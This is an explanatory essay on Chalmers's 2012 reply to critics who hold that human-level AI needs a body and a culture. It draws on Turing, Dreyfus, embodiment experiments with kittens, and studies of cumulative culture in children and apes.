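# Can AI be given a body and a culture? Replies to the claim that intelligence requires both, and what they would cost

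## What are the objection and the reply?

Some critics argue that human-level intelligence requires a body and a culture. On their view, a person becomes intelligent by seeing, touching and moving about in a world, and by learning from people who already have a language, tools and a store of knowledge. A program on a server has no body or upbringing, so these critics expect it to fall short of human intelligence however much computing power it has. In *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to his critics, the philosopher David Chalmers answers that AI can have both. Engineers can put it in a robot among other intelligent systems, or they can copy a brain into software along with the world around it.

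The exchange had begun two years earlier, with an article of the same main title. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) took up the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a more intelligent successor, which could do the same in turn. Writers on the subject call this runaway growth an intelligence explosion, or the singularity. Chalmers thought academics had neglected the idea, and he broke it into numbered premises so that anyone who disliked the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

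In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the article, gave two issues to 26 commentaries on it by philosophers, AI researchers, an economist, a physicist and others. By Chalmers's count, about seven rejected the singularity outright, and he said four of those did so without really engaging his arguments. Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn, who raised the matter of bodies and culture, are both among the four. That may be why his answer to them takes up only about a paragraph in a paper that also has two dozen other commentaries to deal with.

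### The emulation argument

Heylighen and Nunn question the first step of Chalmers's case, that there will be AI at all. Chalmers reserves the word "AI" for an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, so a chess program does not count. Later steps of his case extend the argument to machines far more intelligent than any person.

His main support for the first step is what he calls the emulation argument. To emulate a brain, in his sense, is to model its internal processes in enough detail that the model behaves roughly as the brain would. The argument has three premises:

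1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate that machine.
3. An emulation of it would be an AI.

He concludes that there will be AI before long, "absent defeaters". By "before long" he means within centuries, which he considers cautious because most enthusiasts predict decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research.

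He supports the first premise by appealing to biology. Every organ of the body appears to be a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, and he thinks the brain is no exception.

The second premise rests on a principle and a trend. The principle is that one can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and can therefore emulate any machine by simulating the physics of its parts. The trend is that scientists understand biological machinery better and better and can model more of it, with no limit in sight. The principle alone does not justify Chalmers's "before long", because a model that is possible in principle may need a computer that nobody can build. Support for that timing has to come from the trend and from the size of the system to be modelled, which starts to matter a good deal once the system includes more than a brain.

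The third premise is nearly true by definition. Chalmers defines an emulation as a system that reproduces approximate patterns of human behaviour, and he counts any such system as AI. He can do so because he stipulates, for the purposes of the argument, that intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs.

With this stipulation, Chalmers does not need to settle a well-known dispute about machine minds. John Searle and Ned Block argued in the early 1980s that even a successful emulation of a brain might have no mind and no intelligence. Chalmers disagrees, at least about systems that copy the brain's internal computational structure as well as its outputs. But machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious, which is enough to make his conclusion interesting. As a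 result, the argument in this form has no bearing on the objection that a disembodied machine might *behave* intelligently but would not understand anything.

Other opponents attack the earlier premises. J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic to argue that humans outdo any machine, and Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computational machine could ever emulate human thought. Chalmers's answer to them matters here because he makes much the same argument in 2012. Penrose, he points out, still regards the brain as a mechanical system, though one that relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Dreyfus denies that the brain follows rules for handling symbols, but his view allows that it may work mechanically at some lower level. In that case, Chalmers replies, people can build artificial systems that exploit the same processes. Adding whatever the critic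 says is missing is a good reply if engineers could do it, but a poor one if they couldn't or if it would take more resources than anyone has.

Chalmers's second argument for the first step was that evolution, a mechanical process, has already produced human-level intelligence, so people should be able to produce it too. After reading the commentaries, he made this argument secondary to the emulation argument.

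### Emulation and simulation

People often use "emulation" and "simulation" interchangeably, and Chalmers himself calls emulation a "close simulation" of internal processes. He follows Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote a report on brain emulation in 2008.

A pendulum clock shows the difference between simulation and emulation. A phone app that draws the clock's face and moves the hands by the phone's timer is a simulation, since it reproduces what the clock shows but not how it works. A program that computes the falling weight, the swing of the pendulum and the wheels that each swing releases is an emulation. The two agree on most days, but on a hot day the real pendulum's metal rod lengthens, the pendulum swings more slowly, and the clock loses time. The emulation loses the same amount if its makers included the metal's expansion, while the app keeps the phone's time.

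Emulating the clock meant choosing a level of detail. The emulation had to include the expansion of the rod, but not every atom in it. Anyone who wants to emulate a brain faces the same choice, with much less idea of what level is right. The clock emulation also needs the temperature of the room, but that is a single number, so the room itself does not have to be emulated. A single number is not enough for a brain, which takes in far more from its surroundings than a clock does and changes them by acting on them.

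Whole brain emulation is the proposal to reproduce a particular brain one-to-one in software. The emulation argument requires somewhat less, because the software could emulate any human brain and would need to match its behaviour only approximately.

### The objections

Heylighen works in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, Heylighen (2012) argued that intelligence depends on dense two-way interaction between an agent and the outside world through its senses and movements, so it could not arise in a closed system. He expected superhuman intelligence to come from a network of people and computers instead. Uziel Awret (2012), the symposium's guest editor, summarized the view of Nunn, a psychiatrist, in *Introduction*: information is inherently contextual, and this complicates any attempt to define intelligence better.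 Chalmers takes Nunn's worry to be that AI will leave out culture.

Those two accounts of Nunn describe slightly different objections. If a piece of information means something only in a context, then the same response may be clever in one society and senseless in another, and nobody can score a machine's intelligence without first saying which context applies. This objection is about how to measure intelligence, while the objection that AI will lack culture is about the machine itself. The two are related, since culture makes up much of the context in which people give information its meaning. But a robot that grew up among people would have a culture, and there might still be no single scale on which to compare its intelligence with theirs. Chalmers partly anticipated this problem in 2010. He allowed that someone might deny that any single property deserves the name "intelligence", or that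 anyone can measure and compare it, but he assumed for simplicity that a measure exists.

In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy bases a separate argument on culture. He holds that humans owe their success as a species largely to cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that grows over generations beyond what any individual could invent. He concludes that people have less to fear from a singularity than many think.

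Awret reads Heylighen as rejecting the first two premises of the emulation argument, because the brain does more than process symbols and is inseparable from its immediate environment. But the objection from embodiment works at least as well against the third premise. Suppose the brain is a machine and engineers emulate it perfectly. If a brain does nothing intelligent without a body to move and a world to move in, the emulation will do nothing intelligent either. This is awkward for Chalmers because he defines intelligence by physical outputs, and the outputs of a bare brain are signals to muscles and glands. Something has to turn those signals into behaviour before anyone can call it intelligent.

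### Chalmers's answer

Heylighen, Nunn and the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, who thought AI would lack understanding, all suggest that intelligence is more than information-processing. Chalmers first replies that nothing in his argument depends on equating the two. He says "understanding" can replace "intelligence" throughout the argument, and emulation will still give reason to expect machines with human-level understanding. This reply is a little hasty, because if understanding is something over and above behaviour, the 2010 stipulation no longer secures the third premise. Chalmers then has to fall back on his further view that a copy of the brain's internal structure would copy the mind as well. Many of his critics do not share that view.

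Chalmers replies briefly that insofar as a body and a culture are crucial to intelligence, "AI can simply build them in." He does not say whether they are crucial. He is not hostile to the idea behind the objection, since he and Andy Clark had earlier proposed that a person's mind can extend into tools and surroundings. Awret also notes that the 2010 article considers brains in a rapidly improving environment as one route to greater intelligence.

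Chalmers's first option is an AI in a robotic body, surrounded by other intelligent systems. The body and its surroundings are real, so nobody has to model them. Chalmers does not say whether the other systems are people or machines. This matters because a robot among people could learn from existing human culture, while a robot among other robots could learn only what they know, and that knowledge would also need a source.

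The other option keeps everything in software. He applies the emulation argument to an embedded system, meaning a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings. The first premise becomes the claim that brain, body and surroundings together form a machine, which is no harder to believe than the original for anyone who already thinks that the parts all obey physical laws. The third premise becomes easier to defend, because the emulated brain now has a body to act with and people to talk to. The second becomes harder to defend, because people must now be able to model a much bigger system, and before long.

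Chalmers concedes that simulating the surroundings "may require more resources than simulating a brain alone", but adds that otherwise the arguments go through as before. He writes of *simulating* the environment, and does not say whether it needs as much internal detail as the brain or, like the clock's room, only has to supply a few of the right inputs. This question is harder to settle for culture than for the physical surroundings, because a culture consists largely of other people, and a modeller who wanted to reproduce them faithfully would have to emulate their brains too.

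Chalmers comes closest to estimating what this would require when he guesses how long it would take, in a reply to another commentator. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky had suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers replied that by the end of this century people will probably be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allowed another century for whatever internal structure remains, and one more "for embodiment and environmental interactions". That puts the emulation of an embedded system at around 2300, still within the timescale of centuries he had given. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and says they are not science. He does not mention culture at that point, so the last century may not include it, and it is hard to infer the amount of computation from a number of years.

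Chalmers also replies to Heylighen's suggestion that machines without values would lack something they need to keep improving, so an intelligence explosion would slow and level off. According to Chalmers, Heylighen's only reason was that values require a rich environmental context. This worry doesn't apply to an AI that already has a rich environment. As before, Chalmers accepts the requirement for the sake of argument and then describes an AI that meets it.

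Whether this meets the objection is still open. Chalmers assumes that a body and a culture can be added to an AI, or modelled in software, and that the AI would then have whatever the critics said was missing. Some critics would agree, but others, including Heylighen, doubt that a simulated world could ever be rich enough.

It is also unclear how many resources the additions would need, and this matters more than Chalmers's passing concession suggests. He lists resource limitations among the possible defeaters, but admits in a footnote to the 2010 article that one could equally take a shortage of resources to show that people never had the capacity. If simulating a body, world and society took few resources beyond those needed to emulate one brain, the distinction would hardly matter. If it took millions of times as many, Chalmers could keep his conclusion, "absent defeaters", and there might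 still be no AI of this kind within the centuries he allows.

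## Why might intelligence require a body and a society?

Alan Turing considered a body and a society in 1948, before AI existed as a field. In "Intelligent Machinery", a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he wrote that the surest way to build a thinking machine was probably to take a whole man and replace his parts with machinery, using cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and motorized hands, with an electronic brain to control them. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, and he thought it would be a serious danger to ordinary citizens there. Even then it would have no contact with food, sex or sport. Turing judged the plan too slow and impractical, and proposed starting with a brain that had at most sight, speech and hearing.

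He then had to find something for such a brain to do. Games and cryptography suited it because they need little contact with the outside world. Learning a language would be more impressive, being more human, but he feared that it depended too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible. (Whatever else they lack, language models have since learned languages from text alone.)

Turing was more definite about the need for other people, writing that "the isolated man does not develop any intellectual power". He thought a man must spend about his first twenty years among others, absorbing their techniques. The man may then make a very few discoveries of his own and pass them on. Turing concluded that the human community as a whole carries out the search for new techniques.

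Turing treated a body as one route to a thinking machine and chose to try another. He thought no human being could do without company. He offered no experiments to support either view, and his report remained unpublished in his lifetime, according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*. Others later supplied the arguments and the evidence.

### Dreyfus on skilled coping

AI got its name at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. Brey (2001) recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus* that AI researchers assumed a computer's logical operations could imitate human thinking. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart traced this assumption to Thomas Hobbes, who held that reasoning is only reckoning, and to Leibniz, who hoped to break every concept down into simple elements and give each object a number. In a chapter on the body in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus said that philosophers from Plato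 to Descartes had regarded the body as an obstacle to reason. AI researchers had to take the same view because their computers had no bodies.

Dreyfus's own account begins with skill. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound and feel of the engine, and usually can't state a rule for it. Dreyfus called this skilled coping, and thought most intelligent behaviour consists of it. On his view, the experienced driver has met so many situations that a new one prompts the right response directly, rather than by a faster run through the learner's rules. She stops to reason only when something goes wrong.

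Intelligence might require a body and a society because both help people notice what is relevant. Chairs, for example, come in too many shapes for a list of features to identify them. They are all things people sit on, and sitting depends on how human bodies tire and bend. Dreyfus remarked that chairs would be no good for sitting if human knees bent backwards like a flamingo's. Chairs also depend on custom, since people who sit on the floor have little use for them. A programmer could write all of this down, but would then need more facts to specify when each fact applied, and Dreyfus saw no end to the task. People don't need the list because their bodies and upbringing have already made some things matter to them and others not.

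This was a serious problem for programs that ran on explicit rules, but it is less of a problem for neural networks, which learn from examples. Dreyfus recognized this, but argued that any two examples resemble each other in countless ways, and that a network would pick out the same resemblances as people only if it had similar needs and a similar body. This is a narrower claim, about human-like intelligence. According to the summary of his position in *Mind Over Machine*, AI is not fundamentally impossible, but a device with human-like intelligence would need a body and a society more or less like ours.

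Some of Dreyfus's other arguments have aged badly. In 1967 he argued that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, which Papert (1968) made fun of in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Robots have since played ping-pong against people. Dreyfus's argument about relevance is better because it doesn't depend on how fast the machines of the day were.

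In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Dreyfus challenged optimists to show how the human context could "either be ignored or programmed". Decades later, Chalmers took up the second option and proposed building the context in. Dreyfus gives a good reason to think that human common sense grew out of human bodies and customs, but he does not show that a system with a different history could never learn what people use chairs for. His argument therefore supports requiring a body and a society only for human-like intelligence. It is unclear how much this helps Chalmers, because he defines AI as having at least the intelligence of an average human, and a machine that always missed what people find obvious might not reach that level.

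### The sensorimotor loop

Dreyfus mostly described what skill is like for the person who has it. The mechanism behind skill is the sensorimotor loop, the cycle in which actions change what is sensed and what is sensed guides action. Someone who leans sideways while looking at two cups on a table sees the nearer one shift further across her view, so she can tell which is closer. Because her brain sent the command to lean, it can also work out how much of the shift came from her own movement and how much from something moving on the table. If she watched a film of the same view, she would see the same shift but have no command to compare it with.

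The loop can also save calculation. A fielder can catch a high ball by watching it and running so that it seems to climb at a steady rate. If the climb seems to speed up, the ball is going over her head and she should back away. If it seems to slow down, she should run in. This is easier than estimating the ball's speed and angle and working out where it will land.

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch based a general theory of cognition on the loop between sensing and acting. They held that perception consists of perceptually guided action, and that the structures of thought grow out of recurring patterns of sensing and acting. They placed the body in a wider biological, psychological and cultural setting, so their theory covers both halves of the objection. On their account, the world an animal perceives depends partly on its body and is not a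 ready-made world copied into its head. They used colour as an example, because species with different eyes divide up the same light differently. Some later enactivists went further and tied cognition specifically to living bodies.

The experiment most often cited for this view used kittens. Researchers already knew that mammals raised without seeing patterns are later poor at visual and spatial tasks, and psychologists such as Donald Hebb and Austin Riesen inferred that the animals needed long exposure to patterns. But Riesen and a colleague found similar deficits in a chimpanzee and in kittens that had seen plenty of nearby objects without being free to move among them, which suggested that seeing alone was not enough.

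Richard Held and Alan Hein set out in 1963 to separate seeing from moving. They used ten pairs of kittens and kept most of them in darkness until one of each pair was strong enough to pull the other. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a lighted drum with striped walls. One kitten walked in a harness attached to a carousel. The other sat in a small gondola on the opposite arm, and a linkage moved and turned it as the first kitten walked. Both kittens saw the stripes go by in much the same way, but only the walking kitten caused the movement.

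Held and Hein then tested both groups of kittens. A cat with normal vision stretches out its paws when someone lowers it towards a surface, and it avoids the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a shallow drop on one side and a deep one on the other. The active kittens reached for the surface and chose the shallow side on every trial. The passive kittens did not reach for the surface, and they chose each side about equally often.

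The passive kittens were less impaired than *The Embodied Mind* suggests when it says they behaved as if they were blind. Their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects. After two days of freedom in a lighted room, they too passed the tests. They had lacked the connection between what they saw and how to move their paws, and they acquired it quickly once they could walk. A kitten in a gondola may also pay less attention to surroundings it cannot affect, in which case some of the difference came from attention and not from movement itself.

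In later work, Hein found that kittens could not learn to guide a reaching paw by sight until they had learned to guide their walking by sight. He suspected that eye movements were even more basic.

These experiments show that cats, and probably other mammals, need to calibrate themselves by walking about as they develop, but not that anything intelligent has to. An engineer can measure where a robot's camera sits relative to its arm and enter the figures, which nobody can do for a kitten. The robot may then reach accurately the first time it moves. The need would also matter more for some brain emulations than for others. A copy of an adult's brain would already contain what the adult had learned by moving, but a copy of a newborn's would have to learn it using a body of some kind.

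An adult brain may still need sensory input to keep working. In the early 1950s, William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott at McGill University paid 22 male students 20 dollars a day to lie on a comfortable bed and do nothing. Translucent goggles let in light but no patterns, gloves and cardboard cuffs limited touch, and a steady hum masked other sounds. Few would stay longer than two or three days. The students had trouble concentrating and did worse on some mental tests, and many hallucinated.

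Expectation may explain some of the symptoms of sensory deprivation. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe had volunteers sign a release form, showed them a "panic" button, and left them alone in an ordinary room for a few hours. The volunteers reported many of the same symptoms, though they had undergone little sensory deprivation.

Together, these studies make it likely that a human brain works badly without varied input, though how badly and how soon is unclear. That is a good reason to give an emulated brain something to sense, but it does not apply to every machine. A chess program, for example, works just as well after waiting for its opponent to move.

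### People who cannot see or move much

People who lack some senses or cannot move freely are not, on the whole, much less intelligent than others, which suggests that human intelligence does not need a full set of senses and free movement. Helen Keller was deaf and blind from the age of 19 months and later took a university degree. Turing used her case in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence to argue that a machine could learn without the usual senses. As KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game* explains, he thought that two-way communication between teacher and pupil was enough for education. Keller is an imperfect example because she had seen and heard normally for more than a year, and she always had touch, through which her teacher spelled words into her hand.

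Children who are blind from birth are better evidence about whether concepts depend on sight. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl who had learned to use words such as "look" and "see" sensibly. When told to look up, she reached up with her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children of about her age turned their faces up. She had worked out that looking means exploring with whatever sense one uses, and she knew that other people did it at a distance. Blindness often slows some early development, but it does not prevent a child from acquiring concepts that seem to depend on sight.

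Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles. Children with its more severe forms never walk, and some never sit up unaided. In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and adolescents with varying severities of the disease and found their general intelligence to be in the normal range. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a child has to crawl, walk and handle objects freely to become intelligent.

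The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a still more extreme case, a woman he called Madeleine, who was born blind and with cerebral palsy and at sixty had never used her hands. Her family had cared for her and read to her all her life, and Sacks found her highly intelligent and well read. Some AI researchers took her as proof that a mind can acquire common sense from language with hardly any help from the body. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine was nothing like a computer, because she had feelings and a body with an inside and an outside, which other people could move around in the world. He argued that all this helped her imagine what they were doing.

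Dreyfus is right that Madeleine had a body. But his reply concedes a lot, because he had emphasized skilled coping so heavily and Madeleine had done very little of it. If being carried about and having feelings is enough, the requirement is much weaker than having a body "more or less like ours". These cases show that human intelligence can develop without any one of the usual senses, and with very little movement. They leave open what would happen to a human being with no sensation at all, and no such person exists to be studied.

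But they all had other people and a language. In *Embedded or embodied*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1996) accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but still found serious faults in his book. The title distinguishes having a place in a society (being embedded) from having a body (being embodied). Madeleine had hardly any of the abilities that Dreyfus stressed, but she was embedded in a family and a language from birth. Cases like hers make the social half of the objection look stronger than the bodily half.

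### Cumulative culture

People are usually said to need a society because of cumulative culture, and Levy also based his argument on it. Many animals learn from each other, but people are unusual in improving on what they have learned and passing on the improved version. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares this to a ratchet, which turns forwards and doesn't slip back. A group that only collects more separate habits does not have cumulative culture in this sense. *Chimpanzees' behavioral flexibility, social tolerance, and use of tool-composites* defines cumulative culture as repeated modification and transmission, through which traits become more complex, efficient or well adapted.

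In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected cases of intelligent people who lacked the right culture for their surroundings. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there comfortably, gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers then found nardoo themselves and ate a lot of it, but they did not follow the full local method of preparing it, which probably removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They grew weaker even though they were full. Burke and Wills died, and King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

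Henrich and his colleagues use such cases against the rival theory that humans spread across the world because each of them is unusually good at improvising solutions to local problems. On that theory, learning from others helps, but people survive mainly by their own reasoning. The explorers could reason as well as anyone, but they had no way of knowing that the fern contained something they needed to remove, and finding out would have taken many careful trials. Still, this is a story about three exhausted men who already had a culture, though one that had developed elsewhere. It shows how much people depend on inherited techniques to survive in a harsh place, but not whether they depend on others for the ability to think at all.

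### Comparing children with apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested a more general idea, which they called the cultural intelligence hypothesis. It holds that humans are born with a talent for learning from and communicating with others, which they use to learn everything else, but not with much more general intelligence than apes. If so, young children should do about as well as apes on problems about the physical world and much better on social ones. If humans simply had more general intelligence, children should be ahead by the same amount on both.

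The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in African and Indonesian sanctuaries and had grown up in close contact with people. Each individual spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days. The physical tasks dealt with space, quantities and causes, and the social tasks dealt with learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what someone sees or intends.

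Overall, and on some of the tasks, the shares of correct responses were:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Following a reward as containers change places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
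| Understanding cues to a hidden reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Pointing to get a reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

The overall pattern matches the hypothesis, though the results on individual tasks fit it a little less well. One task, with only three trials, made up the whole social learning scale and so a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees would shrink from 38 percentage points to about 20. The children did no better than the apes at pointing. They also beat the chimpanzees on all three causal tasks that required judgment rather than handling a tool. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that this allowed another explanation, that humans are distinctively good at grasping hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case.

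The apes were also taking tests that humans had designed and administered. The researchers replied that earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no significant difference between apes dealing with humans and apes dealing with their own kind. In a separate test of temperament, the children were shyer than the apes about new people and objects.

A bigger difficulty in judging whether intelligence requires a society is that the children already had one. They had spent two and a half years with German-speaking families and had been using language for about a year, so the results cannot separate inborn talents from what the children had already learned. The researchers asserted that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills, but they didn't test this, and nobody ethically could. The few known cases of children who grew up in near isolation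 are not much help, because most of them also suffered severe abuse or neglect.

At two and a half, a child already has a much larger brain than an ape but is no better than a chimpanzee at many practical problems. Adults are far better, and the most likely explanation seems to be years of learning from other people, though the brain also goes on maturing. Seed and Tomasello (2010) argue that all primates perceive much the same world of objects in space, and that humans acquired their special skills as they developed a cultural way of life. This is good evidence about how humans become intelligent. But apes are also intelligent, and they can match a toddler on physical problems without anything like the toddler's culture, so the same results count against the idea that every kind of intelligence needs a culture.

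### The puzzle box

Herrmann's team tested individuals one at a time. Dean, Kendal and colleagues, in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), studied groups to see whether one solution would build on another. They made a box that opened in three stages. Sliding a door gave a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The apes and monkeys got carrot, then apple, then grapes. Children got stickers that were larger and more attractive with each stage.

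The 35 children, aged three and four, worked in eight groups at Scottish nurseries and had two and a half hours with the box. Fifteen reached the third stage and another four reached the second. The 33 chimpanzees, in four groups, had the box for 30 hours per group. One reached the third stage and four more reached the second. A group of 22 capuchin monkeys had the box for 53 hours. Two reached the second stage and none reached the third.

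The chimpanzees might have failed only because they had no skilled companion to learn from. To check, the researchers trained one female from each of four further groups to open the box completely, then returned her to her group. According to the supplement by Dean and colleagues, these females reached the third stage about 150 times in an average three-hour session. The other chimpanzees still did not do much better.

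The children behaved very differently at the box from the animals. The researchers counted 23 cases of one child teaching another, always in words, such as saying which button to push. Children gave away stickers 215 times, while no chimpanzee or capuchin ever voluntarily gave away food. Only the children copied what they had just seen more often than not. Children who received more teaching and more gifts, and who copied more, tended to get further. All fifteen who reached the third stage had at least one of these advantages, while seven of the eight who solved nothing had none. The data did not support several rival explanations, including that thieves discourage inventors and that dominant animals keep the others away.

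Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity were responsible for the children's success. They thought the reverse unlikely, since they saw no reason why solving the box should make others teach a child or give it stickers. But children in the same group affect each other. Once one child has opened the box, that child can teach the others and has more stickers to share, so the others will both get further and receive more help. With only eight groups, it is hard to tell how much of the correlation comes from this. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, a later review, discusses whether, on a longer timescale, teaching produced cumulative culture or resulted from it.

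The primatologist Victoria Horner raised other doubts in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*. She wondered whether the children would have shared so readily if they had been working for sweets. In her view, the study did not show that chimpanzees totally lack cumulative culture. She thought they have the right elements for it, including imitation and perhaps some teaching, but take longer to invent things and need more demonstrations.

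Later experiments partly support her view. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, a puzzle box that none of them could work after three months. They then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill. So chimpanzees can learn from each other a skill they failed to invent, which is one of the things a ratchet needs.

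Chimpanzees are less willing than children to give up a method that still works. In the experiments in *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, only a small minority of chimpanzees switched to a better method after watching a companion use it, although most switched once the researchers made the old method much less efficient. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) tested 167 American children aged three to five on a similar problem in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, and most switched. If this difference holds up in the wild, it would help explain why chimpanzee techniques change so little.

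*Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* takes seriously another possibility, that accumulation follows from social transmission itself and does not depend on special human abilities. Psychologists study this with chains in which each individual learns from what the previous one produced, and they look for structure that builds up. If transmission is enough, a society of fairly simple learners could accumulate some knowledge. But the gap between chimpanzees cracking nuts and people building telescopes suggests that human abilities greatly affect how far accumulation goes.

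These experiments show that human children are unusually good at using what others know, though they don't compare intelligence with and without a society, because all the participants had one. The history of technology shows how much knowledge there is to use. The case that human development requires other people is therefore strong, and stronger than the case that it requires free movement or any particular sense.

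Only part of this case applies to intelligence of every kind. No learner with limited time, whether a child or a machine, can rediscover everything that thousands of people found out over centuries, so it has to get most of that knowledge from elsewhere. That does not mean it has to live among others. Many spiders build good webs without ever meeting their parents, because they inherit the method in their genes. But evolution is too slow to have supplied the method for preparing nardoo to men who needed it within weeks. They could have learned it from their neighbours, or perhaps from a careful enough written account, if anyone had made one.

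## Which versions of the objection does the reply answer?

Chalmers's offer to build a body and a culture into AI meets the objection only if the built versions would do whatever the critics think the real ones do. The critics don't agree about what that is. Someone who says that intelligence requires a body and a society could mean any of five things:

1. The upbringing claim: a mind needs a body and a society in order to become intelligent.
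2. The upkeep claim: it needs them in order to keep working.
3. The loop claim: intelligence doesn't happen inside the brain. It consists in the whole cycle of brain, body and world acting on one another.
4. The living-body claim: only a living body will do, one that keeps itself going and can die.
5. The society claim: the intelligent thing is the society, and individual people are parts of it.

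People often use evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. The experiment with kittens in a gondola supports the upbringing claim, at least for cats, but writers cite it in favour of the loop claim. On the upbringing claim, intelligence needs a body and a society to develop but can then do without them, while on the loop claim they remain part of it.

### The argument for an embedded system

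Chalmers doesn't write out the emulation argument for an embedded system. In the form of the original it would run:

1. A human brain, its body and its physical and cultural surroundings together form a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate that machine.
3. An emulation of it would contain an AI.

The third premise now has to say "contain", because an emulation of a woman in a village is mostly village.

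The upbringing, upkeep and loop claims are objections to the third premise of the original argument, and the new version gives these critics what they asked for. The living-body claim also applies to the new form of that premise, because a computer model of a living body is not alive. The society claim is an objection to the word "contain", because if only the village is intelligent, there is no AI inside it.

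The new version also raises a problem that Chalmers doesn't discuss. He measures intelligence by a system's physical outputs, but the emulated woman's outputs move only her simulated arms, and the computer produces no output until someone connects it to a screen. If what she does inside the simulation counts as behaviour, which seems fair, then she is an AI. But to transform the world, as Chalmers expects AI to do, she needs at least a way to send letters out of the simulation.

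### Becoming intelligent and staying intelligent

Chalmers can answer the upbringing and upkeep claims fairly easily. A copied adult has already had an upbringing, and a robot or an emulated infant could go through one. Giving an emulated brain continued sensory input takes more computing, but that is not an objection in principle.

In 2012 Chalmers left open whether bodies are crucial at all. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), he argued that a mind could in principle think without ever having had any senses. He asks the reader to imagine a system with no senses or mental imagery that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system is easy to imagine, and he holds that anything imaginable in this way is possible unless someone finds a reason why it isn't. He looks for such a reason in theories that tie thought to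 sensory experience, the body, action or tools. In each case he finds it plausible that *some* thought depends on these things, but much less plausible that *all* thought does. For example, the concept of two doesn't seem to involve seeing, though the concept of red probably does.

He rejects the upbringing claim for minds in general but accepts something close to it for humans. He thinks a baby born with no working senses, including those that register the state of its own body, would very probably never learn to think.

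Chalmers's thinker without senses could not fully grasp what "red", "painful" or "walking" mean. It also could not think about *that cup* or about Barack Obama, because it would have no connection with either. It could do much of this if it could read and write. The word "Obama" would reach it through a chain of speakers that began with Obama himself, and Chalmers thinks this is enough for it to think about him, just as people who have never met him can think about him when they read a newspaper.

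By his own account, this is more a "brisk overview" than a decisive argument. Imagining a system that does arithmetic without senses doesn't show how anyone could build one. A thinker confined to arithmetic and logic would also fall well short of an average human, so it would not meet his 2010 definition of AI. The thinker that can read and write is a better candidate, but it gets its knowledge of the world from people who have bodies and a language. The argument therefore weakens the claim that intelligence requires a body more than the claim that it requires a culture.

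### Heylighen on closed systems

Heylighen gave several reasons for thinking that a brain in a box would not become superhumanly intelligent. One is that the bottleneck lies in the engineered sensors and effectors with which a machine senses and acts, so faster processors alone would not help much. Even if he is right about robots, a bottleneck only causes delay, and Chalmers allows centuries. It doesn't affect the software option, because a program can feed simulated sights and sounds straight into an emulated brain. The argument has more force against the later steps of Chalmers's case, in which AI rapidly makes better AI. If that progress depends on experiments that thinking faster can't speed up, such as growing crops, the AI will spend most of its time waiting for results.

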